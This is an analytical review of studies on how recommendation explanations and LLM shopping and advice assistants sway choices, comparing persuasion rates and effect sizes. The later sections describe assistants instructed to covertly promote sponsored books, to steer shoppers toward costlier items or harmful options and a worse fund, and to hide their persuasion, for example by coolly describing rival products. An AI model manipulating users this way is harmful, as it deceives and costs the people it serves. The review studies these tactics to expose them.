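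An odds ratio is the number by which a text multiplies the odds of a greener pick. Halimeh and colleagues adjusted theirs for age, gender, environmental values and several other characteristics. With a ratio of 2.39, the share of people picking a greener item was about 1.35 times as large (69% versus 51%), not 2.39 times. The benefit text raised the odds about as much as three extra points on the study's seven-point scale of environmental values.

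The persuasion rates were calculated for this report from the published shares. Of the people who would otherwise have picked an ordinary item, the benefit text persuaded a net 37% and the popularity text 33%, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Praise in the film experiment persuaded about 15%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to conclude that green benefits persuade better than praise for a film, but the comparison suggests that text can have a large effect when nothing else distinguishes the options.

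Halimeh and colleagues conclude that a plain mention of the credential does not change choices, but the measured rise of 3 percentage points has a margin of error of 12, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 15. The direct comparisons between texts are more convincing. The benefit text beat the plain mention by 15 points and the popularity text beat it by 13, again with margins of about 12, though the 13-point gap is close to what chance could produce.

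The more persuasive texts were also longer, at about 37 words against 29 for the plain mention. The researchers separately estimated an odds ratio of 1.24 for the effect of length, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.84. They argue that even 1.84 is too small to explain their results. That limit is smaller than both odds ratios measured against no mention, but the popularity text's odds ratio against the plain mention is 1.75, so length could account for that gap. Length is unlikely to account for the benefit text's 2.21.

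The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels. In both, people who saw either of the two persuasive texts picked the greener option 62% to 71% of the time. The benefit text is therefore less likely to have worked only by explaining an unfamiliar certificate, because most people know what recyclable packaging is. But with about 65 people per condition in each half of the study, only a very large difference between coffee and hotels would have shown up.

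### The badge beside the text

The greener items also had a visual sustainability badge in all three conditions that mentioned the credential, but not in the no-mention condition. The 3-point rise from the plain mention is therefore the combined effect of the mention and the badge.

Both groups saw the badge, so it can't by itself explain why the benefit text beat the plain mention. But the benefit text may need the badge to work. Halimeh and colleagues added the badge after a pilot with 40 people suggested that text alone had markedly weaker effects. Using the plain mention as the control group gives persuasion rates of 33% for the benefit text and 28% for the popularity text, but both texts appeared next to a badge. A fifth condition, with the benefit text and no badge, would show the effect of the text alone.

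### What people said about the texts

After choosing, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the average without any mention of the credential, and how much each text changed it:

| Measure | No mention | Plain mention | Benefit text | Popularity text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts conveyed sustainability well | 4.01 | +1.20 | +1.67 | +1.33 |
| The texts helped me choose | 5.34 | +0.47 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
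| The texts were clear | 6.11 | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| The choice was difficult | 3.60 | −0.21 | −0.84 | −0.40 |
| I am satisfied with my choice | 5.78 | +0.07 | +0.07 | +0.04 |

The large increases in the first row are almost automatic, because people in the no-mention group had read nothing about sustainability. The second row is more informative. Participants found the plain mention about as helpful as the benefit text, but the benefit text raised the share who chose a greener item by 15 percentage points, a difference that ratings alone would not have shown.

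The plain mention may still have helped people choose. Some could have used it to find the greener hotel and others to avoid it, perhaps because they distrust green claims, so the total choosing it would have stayed about the same.

Only the benefit and popularity texts made the choice feel detectably easier. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that these texts gave people a simple reason to choose one of several equally good options. That is plausible, but participants rated how difficult the choice was after making it, so the order of events is unclear.

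Greener products sometimes cost more, so hiding prices removed an obvious reason to turn them down. The purchase was also imaginary, which can make people more generous toward a good cause. For both reasons, the 69% is probably higher than it would be in a real shop. Halimeh and colleagues cite evidence that such interventions often have much larger effects in academic studies than when organisations use them at scale.

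### The same advice with and without reasons

In the coffee and hotel study, the software recommended all four items, and the text gave reasons to choose some of them. When a recommender singles out one option instead, the advice may persuade people even if the reasons add nothing. To separate the effects of the advice and the reasons, a study has to give everyone the same advice and show the reasons to only some participants.

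Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested AI investment advice on 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system and could then revise their own. Half saw an aggressive portfolio and half a cautious one. Within each half, 100 people also read a short rationale and 100 saw only the numbers. Each person could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

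A portfolio isn't a yes-or-no choice, so the persuasion rate doesn't apply. Choi and colleagues instead place each portfolio *p* on a line between the cautious recommendation *C*, at 0, and the aggressive recommendation *A*, at 1:

position = (*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) / |*A* − *C*|²

With only two products, *C* might be 80% bonds and 20% shares, and *A* the reverse. Someone who holds half of each has a position of 0.5. The *pass-through* is the average gap in position between people who saw *A* and people who saw *C*, adjusted for where they started. It would be 0 if everyone ignored the advice and 1 if everyone copied it.

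Pass-through was 0.32 without a rationale and 0.41 with one. The difference of 0.09 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the experiment doesn't establish that the rationale mattered, but it could have had a worthwhile effect. The aggressive portfolio had 30% in one very risky fund, and the cautious one had 5%. If pass-through were the same for every product, seeing the aggressive advice rather than the cautious advice would raise a person's holding in that fund by about 8 percentage points without the rationale and 10 with it.

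The advice itself influenced what people chose. Of the 400 participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation they had seen. On average, those who made changes moved about halfway to the recommendation.

The rationales were a weak test of slanted text because they used almost the same argument for opposite advice. The rationale for the aggressive portfolio described it as "balanced", and the one for the cautious portfolio described it as aiming to balance stability and returns. Neither gave a reason to take more or less risk. Participants could also see each product's past returns and risk grade, so the rationale added little information. In this respect it was closer to the plain mention of a hotel's certificate than to the benefit text.

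### A recommendation with no reasons at all

In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) tested a "recommended" label with no explanation. They built two fictitious shops, one with 18 backpacks and 164 participants, the other with 24 hotels and 239 participants. Half of the participants in each shop saw one randomly chosen item marked as recommended.

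Köcher and colleagues report that 6.7% of participants chose the recommended backpack and 3.8% chose the recommended hotel, compared with the 5.6% and 4.2% expected from random picking. They conclude that the label did not persuade people to take the recommended item.

However, these percentages may hide an effect, because they seem to include people who saw no recommendation. The paper's regression statistics imply that 81 people saw a recommended backpack and 120 a recommended hotel, but no whole number of people out of 81 gives 6.7%, and none out of 120 gives 3.8%. The percentages do match 11 out of 164 and 9 out of 239. If all 11 and all 9 had seen the label, which only the original data can confirm, the rates would be about 14% for backpacks and 7.5% for hotels. The backpack rate would be more than twice the chance rate and unlikely to be luck. The persuasion rates would be about 8%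 for backpacks and 3% for hotels, instead of roughly zero.

The label also affected which other items people chose. Participants chose backpacks that weighed 2.26 kilograms on average when the recommended one was light, and 2.60 kilograms when it was heavy. People who took the recommended backpack would account for part of this difference. The rest suggests that a recommendation can increase sales of similar items, which would not show up in a count of picks for the promoted item.

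### When people start with a favourite

*Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders* (Forstner, Starke and Trattner, 2026) reports two studies in which the options were deliberately unequal. The participants, 150 people in the United States in the first study and 200 in the second, named their favourite and least favourite kinds of news. Each then chose twice between an article from their favourite category and one from their least favourite.

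The researchers tried to make the less appealing article more attractive by adding a sentence that addressed a common reason for avoiding news. One version described the article as fact-checked, another as focused on solutions, and a third as backed by "82% of readers your age in your region". The computer assigned these sentences at random, so they appeared whether or not they were true of the article.

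In the second study, participants choosing between soft news articles, such as sport and entertainment, picked the less appealing one 16.7% of the time when it had no explanation and 23.7% when it had one. For hard news, such as politics and crime, the shares were 34.2% and 35.2%. Averaging the two kinds of news gives a rise from about 25% to 29%, with a margin of error of about 11 points, and a persuasion rate of about 5%. The first study is harder to interpret because its control text, "You might also like this article", was itself an explanation, and because the texts were, by chance, assigned unevenly.

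The studies give no good evidence that the sentences worked, but the title's "Fail to Persuade" is too strong. The popularity text in the coffee and hotel study multiplied the odds by 1.89, which would raise an article's share from 25% to 39%. In the second news study, 34% of people chose the less appealing article when they read the line about 82% of readers, and the margin of error for a single sentence was about 15 points. The line could therefore have been as persuasive as the coffee and hotel text without the study detecting it.

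Forstner and colleagues put more weight on attention. In their first study, the estimated chance of picking the less appealing article was 5% for people who said its explanation had not caught their attention and about 50% for those who said it had caught it strongly. But participants answered that question after choosing, and picking an article may well have made them remember its explanation as more striking. The result therefore doesn't show that a more striking explanation would lead more people to pick an article.

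Halimeh and colleagues report more encouraging results from two studies of recipes. Starke and colleagues (2024) used sentences about nutritional trade-offs to steer people toward healthier recipes and away from popular ones. El Majjodi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write explanations from each recipe's nutritional information, which influenced choices about as effectively as traffic-light nutrition labels.

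### What equal options leave out

Because the options were equally matched, Halimeh and colleagues expected half of the no-mention group to pick a greener item, and 51% did. The film experiment had no such check on its neutral shares. Close choices are also the easiest to shift, so a few hundred people were enough to detect the effect.

The drawback is that there is no inferior item to steer people toward. A traveller who picks the Green Key hotel because of the benefit text still gets the pool and Wi-Fi she asked for. She had no predicted favourite, so no pick can count as non-preferred. The 37% persuasion rate measures how often the text decided a close choice, but doesn't directly measure how often it would override a preference. The unchanged satisfaction is also unsurprising, since all four hotels offered what she had put at the top of her list.

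A better test would vary how unequal the options are. The researchers could show some participants the four matched hotels and show others a set where the hotel with the benefit text lacks the pool. They could then widen the gap step by step to find out how much a traveller will give up for a hotel with a more attractive description.

### Trading one advantage against another

Conjoint analysis, a market research method, can measure such trade-offs. In *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations*, Coba, Zanker and colleagues (2018) used it to study summaries of other guests' ratings, a common kind of explanation. They asked 182 people to make 16 choices, each between two hotels. The instructions said the hotels were equally preferable in cost, location and facilities, and told participants to consider only the ratings.

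The table gives the estimated effect of each difference on the log-odds, and the share who would pick the favoured hotel if the two differed in nothing else:

| Favoured hotel | Other hotel | Effect on log-odds | Share picking the favoured hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of 4.3 | Average rating of 3.7 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 70 ratings | 20 ratings | 0.89 | 71% |
| Ratings from "similar users" | Ratings from all users | 0.37 | 59% |
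| Ratings that vary less | Ratings that vary more | 0.18 | 54% |

The "similar users" label is the closest of these to a change of wording, because the numbers beside it can be identical. Its persuasion rate is 18%, measured against an even split. But similar users are only a fraction of all users, so a service that uses the label has fewer ratings to show. By the same estimates, only 37% would pick a hotel with 20 ratings from similar users over one with 70 ratings from all users.

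These effects are probably larger than they would be on a booking site, where people can also weigh the price and the photographs. In an earlier study, *Exploring Users' Perception of Collaborative Explanation Styles* (Coba, Zanker and colleagues, 2018), participants chose among films they were told to treat as equal, and the average rating again mattered more than the number of ratings. The researchers then excluded anyone who said they had relied on gut feeling. Those people are the least likely to use the ratings, so excluding them also exaggerates how much the ratings influence a typical viewer.

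The same method could combine explanations with real advantages. In log-odds, the benefit text was worth about 0.8 more than the plain mention. Suppose a pool is worth 1.5 to the traveller on the same scale, and she chooses between a hotel with a pool and one without. With a plain mention on both, she would pick the hotel without the pool 18% of the time. If that hotel had the benefit text instead, she would pick it 33% of the time, giving up the pool in about 15 more choices out of 100.

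## Shopping assistants told to promote particular products

The benefit text in the hotel study was two sentences long, and the software chose the four hotels fairly, regardless of the text shown with them. A shopping assistant built on a language model has more ways to steer a customer. It can ask what she likes, pick a few products out of thousands, and write a lot about one and very little about another.

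Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments on shopping assistants told to promote particular products. The first took place in January 2026 with 1,209 regular e-book readers in the United States. Participants chose from 5,495 Kindle titles, priced from $2.99 to $10, that Goodreads users had listed among the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. When choosing, they expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the price of the book instead.

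### Promoting one book in five

The computer promoted a random fifth of the books that each participant saw, so on average the promoted books suited participants as well as the others did. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a promoted book about 20% of the time.

The three groups shopped in different ways:

- The search group typed queries into an ordinary search page. It listed ten books at a time, with two promoted books at the top.
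- The chat placement group told an assistant what they wanted to read. The assistant searched the catalogue and displayed five books in a row, with the promoted book first. Every book kept its original catalogue description.
- The persuasion group used the same kind of chat, again with the promoted book first. This time the assistant wrote its own description of each book, under instructions to "strongly nudge the user to select sponsored products".

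| Group | People | Chose a promoted book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 402 | 22.4% | 33.1% |
| Chat placement | 403 | 26.8% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 37.6% |

### Where the book appears and what the assistant writes

The search and chat placement groups differed in several ways. The search group used a search box and saw ten books per page, while the chat group talked to an assistant and saw five. The share choosing a promoted book was 4 percentage points higher in the chat group, with a margin of error of 6, and this gap combines the effects of all these differences. Coming first in the chat seemed to help a little, because the chat group's 26.8% is reliably above the 20% baseline, while the search group's 22.4% is not.

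The chat placement and persuasion groups had the same interface, the same number of books and the promoted book in the same position. The 34-point gap between them, with a margin of error of about 6 points, must therefore come from what the assistant wrote. This comparison is more informative than the one in the paper's abstract, where persuasion "nearly triples" the share seen with search, because that figure combines the effects of the text and the interface. Compared with chat placement, persuasion slightly more than doubled the share.

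Besides slant, the two chat groups differed in the source of their text, which came from the catalogue in the placement group and from the assistant in the persuasion group. An assistant that explains why a book fits a reader's request might make any book more appealing. But if it were equally enthusiastic about all five books, a randomly promoted one would gain little, except perhaps from being read first. Most of the 34 points must therefore come from the assistant treating the books unequally. A fourth group, in which the assistant wrote the descriptions but had no product to promote, would show how much.

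The effect is larger than those of fixed texts. The persuasion rate, as economists define it, is 47%, compared with about 15% for praise in the film experiment and 37% for the benefit text about green hotels and coffees.

Part of the difference may arise because the assistant could praise one book and criticise the other four, while the film experiment slanted one film at a time. Praise raised a film's log-odds of being chosen by about 0.4, and criticism lowered them by about 0.2. If the assistant's praise and criticism had been equally strong, praising the promoted book and criticising all its rivals would have added 0.6 to its log-odds and raised its share from 27% to about 40%. The actual share was 61%. The comparison between books and films is rough, but it suggests that the assistants' texts were also stronger than the film experiment's four short points from reviews.

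Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned participants in the chat groups to one of five leading models of the time. In the persuasion group, 48% of those who talked to GPT-5.2 chose a promoted book, as did 63% to 68% of those who talked to the other four. No two models differed reliably after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers conclude that current frontier models as a class have this ability to persuade. Each model had only about 80 participants, so the study could have missed quite large differences between models. GPT-5.2's share was still well above its 29% with catalogue text.

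The study counts how often participants picked promoted books, but a participant may have preferred the promoted book anyway. The search tool ranked books by similarity to the participant's request, so the best match is the closest thing to a predicted favourite. If the promoted book was the best match in one set out of five, at most 20 of every 61 promoted picks were also best matches, and at least 41 went to a promoted book over a closer match. But hundreds of books would suit a request for fiction about the Second World War, and the closest match to those words may not be the one the participant would enjoy most.

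### A book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. The persuasion group kept their books slightly more often than the other two groups, but no difference was significant after correction. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that people in both chat groups would keep their books more often than people who used search, but the data did not support this.

They still see the result as a sign of "genuine conviction", arguing that people whom the assistant had merely pressured into choosing a book would readily have given it up for cash. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the same result more cautiously, as no significant decline in that one measure.

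The persuasion group kept their books 7 points more often than the chat placement group, with an interval from 2 points less often to 17 points more often. A large drop across the whole group is therefore unlikely, and so is widespread regret. But persuasion changed the choices of only about 34 people in 100, so the group average could hide some regret among them. If the true drop was 2 points and came entirely from those 34, they kept their books about 5 points less often. The same calculation against the search group allows a drop of about 12 points.

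The timing of the question is a bigger problem. Participants answered just after reading the assistant's pitch, before they had read the book. In Bilgic and Mooney's terms, the offer tests *E*, what the reader expects, but not *A*, what she thinks once she knows more. A misleading pitch that raises her expectations should also make her more likely to keep the book. The test can therefore support the claim that people believed the assistant, but not the claim that it found them a good book.

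Participants also placed little monetary value on the books they chose. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet 62% of the persuasion group preferred a dollar to their book. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the cash. The test misses any drop in value that doesn't cross one dollar, such as from 80 cents to 20.

Most people in both groups preferred the dollar, but their survey answers showed much more interest in the book. On a scale from 1 to 5, the persuasion group rated their likelihood of reading it within a month at 4.29 on average, and the search group at 4.25.

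### Lukewarm descriptions of rival books

Salvi and colleagues defined eleven techniques to find out how the assistants persuaded people, six that make a book more attractive and five that make it less attractive. Three language models labelled every description, and a label counted only when all three agreed. These labels closely matched those of two researchers on a sample of 75 descriptions, although the researchers agreed with each other least often about which descriptions were flat.

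The table covers the six most relevant techniques. For the persuasion group, the middle column gives the difference between how often the assistant used each technique for promoted books and how often it did so for their rivals. The last column gives an estimate of how much more often people chose a promoted book when the assistant applied the technique completely one-sidedly than when it treated all books alike. These estimates use 1,207 conversations, including those from the second experiment.

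| Technique | Promoted books minus rivals | Change in promoted picks, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings | −55 points | +21 (11 to 31) |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 points | +19 (8 to 30) |
| Link to the reader's own tastes | +65 points | +12 (4 to 20) |
| Unverifiable claims of acclaim | +43 points | +4 (−4 to 12) |
| Popularity as a reason to read | +33 points | −3 (−11 to 6) |
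| Superlatives and emotional language | +96 points | −8 (−22 to 7) |

Caveats about rival books had the strongest association with success. The researchers' labelling guide gives the example "Well-written, though some readers found the pacing slow". Flat descriptions, such as those giving little more than the genre, came next. Descriptions of promoted books were 67 words longer on average. Outright false claims were rare and only 3 points more common for promoted books, so checking the assistants' statements against the catalogue would have caught very little of the slant.

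Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants influence choices more by talking down the alternatives than by talking up the promoted book. The evidence for this comparison is weak. Almost every promoted book got superlatives and emotional language, so there were hardly any conversations without them for comparison. The estimates for caveats and for links to the reader's tastes also differ by only 9 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points if the two estimates are independent.

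These associations also don't show that the wording caused the picks, because the assistant chose its words to suit each conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a cosy mystery. If the promoted book is a cosy mystery and the other four are grim thrillers, even an honest assistant would warn her that the thrillers are dark, and she would probably pick the mystery even without the warning. If the promoted book is a thriller and the others are cosy mysteries, the assistant has less to warn her about, and she is more likely to pick one of the others. Caveats about rival books would then be more common when readers picked the promoted book, even if the caveats never changed anyone's mind. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that features of the conversation may have produced both the wording and the choice.

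An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning the wording. One assistant would praise the promoted book and describe its rivals normally, a second would describe the promoted book normally and its rivals coolly, a third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. The film experiment gives some reason to doubt that describing rivals coolly would have the larger effect, since critical sentences hardly put people off a film. But only one film in that experiment had critical text, while an assistant can play down every rival at once.

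### Spending more of a fixed budget

Readers who chose a promoted e-book paid nothing extra for it, but in Zac and Gal's *The price of advice* (2025), a more expensive choice left the shopper with less money. Zac and Gal gave 265 people in a laboratory 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and participants kept whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary search, one used ChatGPT, one used Gemini, and a fourth used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer shoppers toward more expensive products within the budget.

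All three groups with an assistant spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the steering assistant, at more than one euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. In one conversation about a black T-shirt, the assistant offered some cheap options and then wrote "why not invest just a bit more". Liking or trusting the assistants doesn't seem to explain the extra spending, because people who used them reported less trust and found the task harder than those who searched.

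The one-euro figure comes from comparing the steering assistant with search, so it includes the effect of using an assistant at all. Zac and Gal attribute part of that effect to which products people see. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the assistants favoured established brands, which often cost more. Comparing the steering version of ChatGPT with the ordinary one isolates the effect of the instruction, but with about 66 people in each group, a small difference would be hard to detect.

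Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference between the groups in the Amazon ratings of what people bought, and concluded that the assistants raised spending without improving quality. Ratings are a crude test of quality because buyers often judge a product against its price. A 9-euro shirt and a 14-euro shirt can both earn four stars even if the second is better made. Asking participants to rate their own shirts after a few weeks would be more convincing.

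### Moving people toward a harmful option

An assistant may change how people judge their options even when it can't change which options they see. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about either money or emotions. Each dilemma had four fixed options, one good for the person and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant and rated them again.

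One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of moving the person toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same kind of aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Money: moved to a harmful option | Money: moved to the good option | Emotions: moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% |
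| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% |

The paper gives two versions of the first column. The abstract gives the money figures as 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim, which narrows the gap from 33 points to about 27. The percentages imply only about 40 people in each group, with three decisions each. If each person's three decisions are counted as one observation, the margin of error is about 21 points, which is smaller than the gap in either version.

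The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people moved to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues infer that a hidden aim is enough to steer people this way, without special expertise. Salvi and colleagues also told the model what to promote but not which arguments to use.

The dilemmas were imaginary, so participants who moved to a bad product lost nothing, and the experiment measured changes in ratings rather than purchases. Its main contribution is defining in advance which options are harmful. The e-book study could not do this because nobody knew which book would have suited a reader best.

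### A paid choice with a right answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants invest in one of two virtual funds, one clearly worse than the other, and paid them real money based on the result. Both funds tracked the same made-up share index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units of play money on each payment into the fund and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

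Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, up to 100 units, and then learned the exact fees and chose a fund. If *x* is the amount invested in each period, the final value is

(*x* − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth is the same for both funds, so the fees alone decide which one is better:

| Invested per period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
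|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 | B |

The switch comes at about 66.7 units. For any whole number of units, one fund pays more no matter how the index moves, so attitudes to risk can't justify choosing the other.

Before choosing, some participants talked to a GPT-5 mini chatbot instructed to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. Others talked to another participant, who earned £2.50 if they chose a particular fund.

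| Advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as a bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The chatbot could therefore help or harm people, depending on its instructions. GPT-5 mini identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests when the researchers simply asked for it, so the chatbot could also have given nearly everyone the right answer.

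The most reliable comparison is between the two columns. Greubel and colleagues ran the groups in different rows on different days, so the participants may have differed between rows, but within each row they chose at random which fund the adviser promoted. The gap between the columns is 53 points for the first chatbot and 31 points for human advisers. People who gave their job as financial adviser did better than the other human advisers, but not as well as the chatbot.

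The chatbot seems to have done more harm than good compared with no advice, because promoting the worse fund lowered the share of people choosing the better fund by 29 percentage points, while promoting the better fund raised it by about 24. However, the persuasion rate was higher when the chatbot promoted the better fund, at about 65% versus 46% for the worse one.

Very little money depended on the choice. The index grew by 18% per period on average, and at 400 units to the pound, someone who invested 100 units per period lost about 6 pence by picking the worse fund. The average loss could not exceed about 9 pence for any investment the experiment allowed. Participants couldn't know this without calculating it, but the small stakes make it hard to say how they would treat advice about their savings.

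Greubel and colleagues also tried to explain why the chatbot was more persuasive than people. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages and used similar arguments, although the chatbot's messages were longer. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini score how persuasive each conversation was, and the chatbot scored much higher. These scores account for a considerable share of the difference in success, but GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's messages, so its scores may be biased towards its own writing. Human judges who didn't know which adviser was the chatbot would be a better test.

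### What a conversation adds to a fixed text

An assistant can adapt its descriptions to what each customer has just told it, unlike the fixed texts in the film experiment. It can call the ghost story brisk if the traveller wants something short, or atmospheric if she wants something to sink into, and both descriptions may be true. In the e-book study, the assistants linked promoted books to the reader's tastes far more often than they linked rival books.

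A conversation is also longer than a two-sentence explanation, and the customer can raise an objection and get an answer, which fixed text doesn't allow.

These experiments don't show how much adaptation or back-and-forth matters, because none of them varied either one separately. Researchers could test each one by saving the descriptions an assistant wrote for one reader and showing them as a fixed page to two groups, one that had made the same request and one that had asked for something else. If the first group picked the promoted book about as often as people in a live chat, the back-and-forth added little. If the second group picked it much less often than the first, the fit between text and reader mattered.

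The assistant can also influence which alternatives a customer considers. A slanted film text leaves the other two films on the screen, but a shopping assistant shows five books out of thousands and could leave out the strongest rival. The e-book study prevented this because the computer chose the promoted book at random from the five the search had found. A commercial assistant would not have this limit, so the 61% may understate what it could do. However, Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, while a shopper at home can check a second source.

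Even the assistant's questions can narrow the choice. An assistant told to promote a ghost story could ask the traveller whether she likes being scared but not whether she likes courtroom dramas. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* treats such questions as a possible means of commercial influence, but its test had no human participants, so their effect on what people pick is unknown.

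## What happens when users are told about the bias

In nearly all of the experiments so far, the researchers knew about the slant and the users did not. A service could tell its users, but that protects them only if several things go right. Suppose the film service puts a "Sponsored" label on the ghost story. The traveller has to notice the label. She has to believe that the flattering text may mislead her, rather than take the label as a sign of honesty or quality. She then has to give the text less weight. She also has to reduce that weight by the right amount, because turning down a film that suits her is also a mistake. An experiment can measure one of these steps without measuring the others.

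### A warning and a label on every promoted book

Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure in their second experiment, with 803 e-book readers. One group of 400 read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and each promoted book carried a "Sponsored" label. The chatbot still had instructions to push those books strongly. In this group, 55.5% chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of the persuasion group in the first experiment, who saw no warning or labels.

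The fall of 5.7 percentage points with disclosure is not statistically significant, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that standard transparency measures do "remarkably little" to weaken the persuasion. Their interval, corrected for ten comparisons, ranges from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Persuasion had raised the promoted share by about 34 points over chat placement, where the assistant showed the promoted book first with its catalogue description. Disclosure could therefore have undone more than two-fifths of that effect, or none of it. A study would need about 1,170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 5.7 points. Disclosure did not make the persuasion harmless, however. Measured against chat placement, the persuasion rate was 39% with disclosure and 47% without.

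The two groups also took part at different times, the undisclosed one in January 2026 and the disclosed one in February, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see the labels. Because the disclosed group got both a warning and labels, the experiment can't separate their effects. Those effects may differ. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where AI models made the choices, a label sharply reduced picks of the promoted software tool in four of five models, while a general warning changed the picks of only one.

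The assistant was instructed to disclose the sponsorship whenever it mentioned a promoted book, but it occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance. A reader who accepted that would notice the sponsorship label and trust the book more because of it.

How often readers picked a promoted book shows how much the group discounted the slanted explanations on average. Readers who discounted them by the right amount would have picked a promoted book about 20% of the time, as chance predicts, or slightly more if coming first still helped. The group picked one 55.5% of the time, so it discounted the explanations far too little. But a share of 20% wouldn't prove that every reader had discounted them correctly. It could also arise if a third of readers ignored the labels and the rest refused every labelled book, including some they would have loved.

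### Hiding the persuasion makes it weaker

The other 403 people in the second experiment talked to an assistant instructed to persuade them without arousing suspicion and to keep its descriptions of all five books similar in length. In this group, 40.7% chose a promoted book, 14.8 points below the disclosed group and 13.8 points above chat placement. That share is about 1.5 times the share with chat placement and 1.8 times the share with search, though Salvi and colleagues write that the strategy "doubled" the share seen with placement alone.

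The disclosed assistant pushed harder than the concealed one, so the results don't show that people are more easily persuaded when they know about the promotion. The concealed assistant gave flat descriptions of rival books far less often, and linked promoted books to the reader's tastes about half as often, relative to their rivals, as the undisclosed assistant in the first experiment. An operator that wants to avoid notice therefore seems to lose some sales. To test how disclosure affects a subtle pitch, the researchers would need to label the concealed assistant's promoted books without changing its descriptions.

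### How the study scored detection

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes marked the books that the assistant or search page seemed to favour. The detection score is the share of a person's marked books that were promoted, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero.

| Group | Reported bias | Score among those who reported it | Score for the whole group |
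|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion, undisclosed | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion, disclosed | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion, concealed | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The last column combines two failures, missing the bias and not knowing which book it favours. For example, two groups of 100 readers who each see five books, one of them promoted, could both score 20%. In one group, 20 people report bias and mark the right book, while the other 80 notice nothing. In the other group, all 100 report bias but mark all five books because they can't tell which one the assistant favours.

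The middle columns show that most people in the persuasion groups reported no bias, but those who did report bias usually marked the right books. The concealed group's score of 9.5% therefore mostly reflects people who did not notice the bias.

The score is harder to interpret for the disclosed group. Salvi and colleagues say that nearly two in three participants failed to identify the promoted books "despite being explicitly warned and shown labels". But the survey asked about bias, not labels, so a participant who saw every label might answer no because she didn't consider an openly labelled advertisement biased. She would score zero even if she could point to each promoted book. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have registered the labels without connecting them to the assistant's advice. Asking participants which books had carried a "Sponsored" label would have measured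 noticing directly.

### Choosing again after the full story

After participants chose between their book and a dollar, the researchers told them what the study was about and which books it had promoted, then let them choose again.

| Group | Kept the book before | Kept it after | Switched to the dollar | Switched to the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
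| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 | 1 |
| Persuasion, undisclosed | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 | 5 |
| Persuasion, disclosed | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 | 3 |
| Persuasion, concealed | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 | 3 |

The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues call these effects modest, but most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 460 people in these groups who had kept their book, 73 gave it up, or about one in six, compared with about one in thirteen in the search group.

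The drop was almost the same with disclosure as without it. If people had learned everything that mattered to them from the warning and labels, the full story should have changed fewer minds in the disclosed group. Salvi and colleagues infer that people learned considerably more from the full story than from the labels. That is plausible, since it described the study as one about manipulation by AI. But the difference between the two drops has a margin of error of about 4 points, so people could already have learned a good part of what mattered to them from the labels.

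Everyone learned about the bias, including people who had picked an unpromoted book. If people gave up their books because they no longer believed the pitch, the drop should occur mainly among those who had picked a promoted one. If they were annoyed at being deceived, the drop could be just as large among the others. Splitting the figures by the kind of book chosen would help distinguish these explanations.

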